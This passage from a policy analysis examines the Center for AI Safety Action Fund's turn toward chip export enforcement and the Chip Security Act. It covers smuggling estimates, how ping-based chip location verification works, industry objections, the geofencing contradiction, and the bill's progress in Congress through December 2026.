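Some of the new requests are harder to explain as translation. Moving the AI Safety Institute to export enforcement would have taken staff away from testing American models, the institute's most useful work for anyone worried about losing control of them. The Action Fund qualified the idea with the word "potentially", but a group that still saw model testing as essential would be unlikely to suggest the move. Drone supply chains have no obvious connection to catastrophic AI risk. Since the two posts on the strategy in March 2025, every post except the one about ASAP has been about the Chip Security Act, which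 the Action Fund presents as a remedy for smuggling to "our adversaries".

The Action Fund most likely kept the same ultimate aim but changed its mind about where to apply pressure. SB 1047 treated the developer as the source of danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* also discusses the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, but its remedies work mostly through rival states and the supply of chips. Whatever the motive, the change is substantial for a congressional office, which receives requests about export enforcement instead of requests to regulate American companies.

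Some people who follow AI safety distrust the security framing for this reason. They fear that "national security" will become a euphemism for holding China back, with safety as a side effect, and that talk of a Chinese threat will make American companies build faster. Trying to contain China could also worsen relations and make a war over Taiwan more likely. Defenders reply that whether these concerns apply depends on the measure, and that checking where exported chips end up only enforces an existing US rule. They add that a country with a longer lead can be more careful.

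That last argument works only if the leading country uses its lead for caution. Between March 2025 and September 2026, the Action Fund publicly argued for lengthening the lead and asked for little that would make American developers slow down or submit to checks. In the September letter, a coalition of 20 did ask for such checks and referred to "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". ARI may well have written those words, but by signing the letter the Action Fund returned in public to the kind of warning that had made CAIS known in 2023.

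## Export controls and the Chip Security Act, 2025 and 2026

An American company generally needs a license to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, but it can sell the same chips to buyers in many other countries. Some of those buyers resell them, and after two or three sales a chip can end up in a Chinese data center. BIS can refuse a license before a chip leaves the country, but it has few ways to find out where the chip is a year later. In 2025, the Action Fund made fixing this problem its main public cause and chose the Chip Security Act as the way to do it.

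### How many chips smugglers move

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* gives an estimate, without naming a study, that 140,000 advanced chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. The number of chips matches the median estimate in a June 2025 CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, which gave a full range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

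That range is wide enough to change the argument. The Action Fund's figures imply a price of about $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, so 10,000 chips would be worth at most $500 million, a tenth of the lower sum it quotes. The Action Fund gives a range for the money but a single figure for the chips, which makes the estimate look firmer than it is.

Chip smuggling happens. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, called it "just a fact" and worried that the agency was catching only a small part of it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion, but he changed his account before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, telling the chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

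Some of the Action Fund's supporting examples are weaker. In endorsing the bill, it linked smuggled chips to the Chinese military's missile simulations. But in the case it describes elsewhere, an American company paid $140 million because its chip software had helped with such simulations, and checking the location of chips would not have prevented that.

The Action Fund also estimates annual Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, at 1.8 million chips, about 13 times its smuggling estimate. Smugglers tend to deal in more powerful chips, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but allowing or forbidding legal sales could easily affect more chips than smuggling does.

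### What the Action Fund asked for

On its priorities page, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls for stronger enforcement by BIS, supported by a public-private foundation. It also wants a registry of the most advanced chips, and geofencing built into the hardware so that a chip stops working in an unauthorized country. In its March 2025 reply to the White House, it also called for mandatory location verification, meaning any method of confirming that a chip is still where its export license allows.

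A registry would record who is supposed to have each chip and where, but it would become wrong as soon as someone lied about a resale. A location check can expose the lie, but only if there is a record to compare the location with. Geofencing goes further by automatically punishing the holder of a diverted chip, without waiting for an investigator.

### What the bill would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the House bill on May 15, 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version.

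*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Under that text, the commerce secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. In practice, most of the work would fall on Nvidia and other chip designers, and on the companies that resell and operate their products.

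The mechanism could use ping-based location checks or non-electronic methods such as audits or inventories at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would decide which option applies. The bill would require only what is practicable with techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

The committee's text is slower and softer than the original.

| | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
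| Security mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the study |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones not until about December 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, assumes that the chip industry secured the delays. She also points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. A company that knows the date of an inspection can move incriminating equipment beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes come at short notice.

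### How a ping locates a chip

Ping-based verification uses the speed of a reply to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the answer. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 0.8 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 160 km there and back, so the chip is within 80 km (50 miles) of the server:

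maximum distance = 200 km per ms × 0.8 ms ÷ 2 = 80 km

If a chip's export papers place it in Singapore but smugglers have taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, a server in Singapore would have to wait at least 26 milliseconds for the chip's reply. The smugglers could not shorten that minimum delay, because it is the time a signal needs to travel through the cable and back.

Cable routes are usually indirect, and switches and busy processors add further delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance, so delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A smuggler could make a chip seem slightly nearer with a direct radio link, because radio waves travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond. Even then, a reply within 0.8 milliseconds would put the chip within 120 km.

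All this assumes that the reply comes from the right chip. Otherwise the smugglers could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer in its place. To prevent this, the server sends a new random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key. The computer in Singapore cannot produce the signature, and if it forwards the number to Shenzhen, it has to wait the full 26 milliseconds. A recording of an old reply fails because the number is new. The weak point is the secret key, since anyone who copied it from the chip could answer from anywhere.

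The Action Fund estimates the method's accuracy at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Either is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China if a trusted server is near the customer. It would be harder to determine which country a data center is in if it were close to the Chinese border.

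A ping also cannot show who is using a chip. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complained in his opening statement about reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every location check because they are where they should be.

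### The objections

Nvidia's slogan against the bill is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Other critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read private messages. The Action Fund replied in December 2025 with *The Chip Security Act*, a list of seven "myths". The Action Fund argues that companies could add ping-based checks through a software update that the chip's owner controls. It says the software would use the same secure channels through which chips already prove their configuration, and could neither read the owner's data nor switch the chip off.

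This is a good defense of pings but a weaker defense of the bill, which lets the Commerce Department choose other mechanisms and consider stronger ones later. The Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes does not ban them. It only provides that nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The Action Fund also promises no new hardware vulnerabilities, but that does not rule out flaws in the new software.

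The Action Fund answers privacy concerns by saying that location data would stay with companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This no longer matches the bill's March 2026 text, which requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A broken connection could therefore eventually lead to a report. The text also allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Such a record would amount to the registry on the Action Fund's list of priorities, and it is hard to reconcile with the assurance that the data would stay with companies.

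The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Action Fund had already answered a similar complaint by pointing to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and to Nvidia's admission that location software was "technically feasible to develop". It called the industry's demand for global testing a Catch-22, because the companies opposed the deployment needed to carry out that testing.

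Later events favor the Action Fund on this point. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses communication delays to help estimate their location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

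After that announcement, "infeasible" is no longer a serious objection. "Untested" still has some force, because a tool that works for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers trying to defeat it. Nvidia has also not given a start date for the requirement.

Two trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and SIIA, warned that tracking would make American chipmakers less competitive. The Action Fund replied that tracking would make them more competitive. It argued that without location checks, BIS must either block sales to risky regions or accept smuggling, but with the checks, BIS could safely approve more exports. U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft revision of the bill, contains the same prediction.

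The Action Fund is probably right that few customers would leave over a location check, since by its own figures Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year. The promised increase in exports is more doubtful. BIS could loosen its rules, but the provisions Rehman quotes don't require it to, and Congress is considering the bill alongside measures that would restrict exports further.

The industry's most practical complaint is about air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks and so cannot answer a ping. The Action Fund replied that operators of such sites could use on-site audits, or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. This answers the complaint, but the most secretive sites would get the kind of check that Rehman considers easiest to cheat.

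### The geofencing contradiction

On its priorities page, the Action Fund supports hardware that makes chips "become unusable if they end up in unauthorized countries". In its December 2025 defense of the bill, the group quotes Nvidia's slogan against kill switches, replies "Neither do we", and praises a clause that names geofencing as an example of what the bill does not require. A chip that shuts itself down after crossing a border has a kill switch, so the two statements cannot both be the group's current position.

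The priorities page is probably the older of the two, so the Action Fund may have changed its position without updating its website. There are good reasons for the change. A 50-mile location error does far more harm if it shuts down a hospital's or an ally's computers than if it leads to a phone call. Dropping geofencing also made the bill easier to defend against Nvidia. But the Action Fund has not publicly explained the change, and critics could reasonably cite the priorities page as evidence that the bill's supporters see location checks as a first step toward remote shutdown.

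### From a separate bill to the defense bill

The House bill began with four Republican and four Democratic sponsors. Huizenga drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* to attach it to the fiscal 2026 defense bill, but the chip bill did not become law that way.

The Action Fund formally endorsed the bill in March 2026, ten months after its introduction. In the endorsement, it thanked five House members but not Foster, the bill's lead Democrat, and misstated the first name of John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish national security think tank, published its own endorsement on March 25. ARI has also supported tighter chip controls.

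The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill the next day, as announced in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The semiconductor association had persuaded no member present to vote against the bill, but if Rehman is right about the deadlines, it had already secured substantial concessions in the text.

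In July 2026 supporters moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, and the Chinese government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defense bill that month by 216 to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

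The fight over the chip measures continued in November. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving them out of the bill to avoid harming the American chip industry.

By then a scandal involving Nvidia had changed the politics of export controls. Lawmakers were investigating the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported on November 24 that many Republicans now expected tighter controls to pass, possibly with enough votes to override a veto.

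Scott first endorsed the three measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. On December 4 the final text was still unpublished and neither chamber had voted on it, so the deadlines in the committee's version could still change.

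### The other chip bills

The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Unlike the Chip Security Act, it covers the use of chips over the internet. The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls, then restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

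An earlier Banks bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Nvidia lobbied successfully in 2025, with White House support, to keep it out of that year's defense bill. At the December hearing, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to fight the measure.

The Action Fund has no known position on any of these three bills. Its silence on GAIN AI is surprising because it argues for the Chip Security Act partly on the grounds that every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American firms, which is also the main argument for GAIN AI. The most likely explanation is political. The Chip Security Act enforces existing restrictions, and the Action Fund could support it by quoting Trump's officials on smuggling. GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH restrict legal sales, and supporting GAIN AI in 2025 would have meant opposing the White House.
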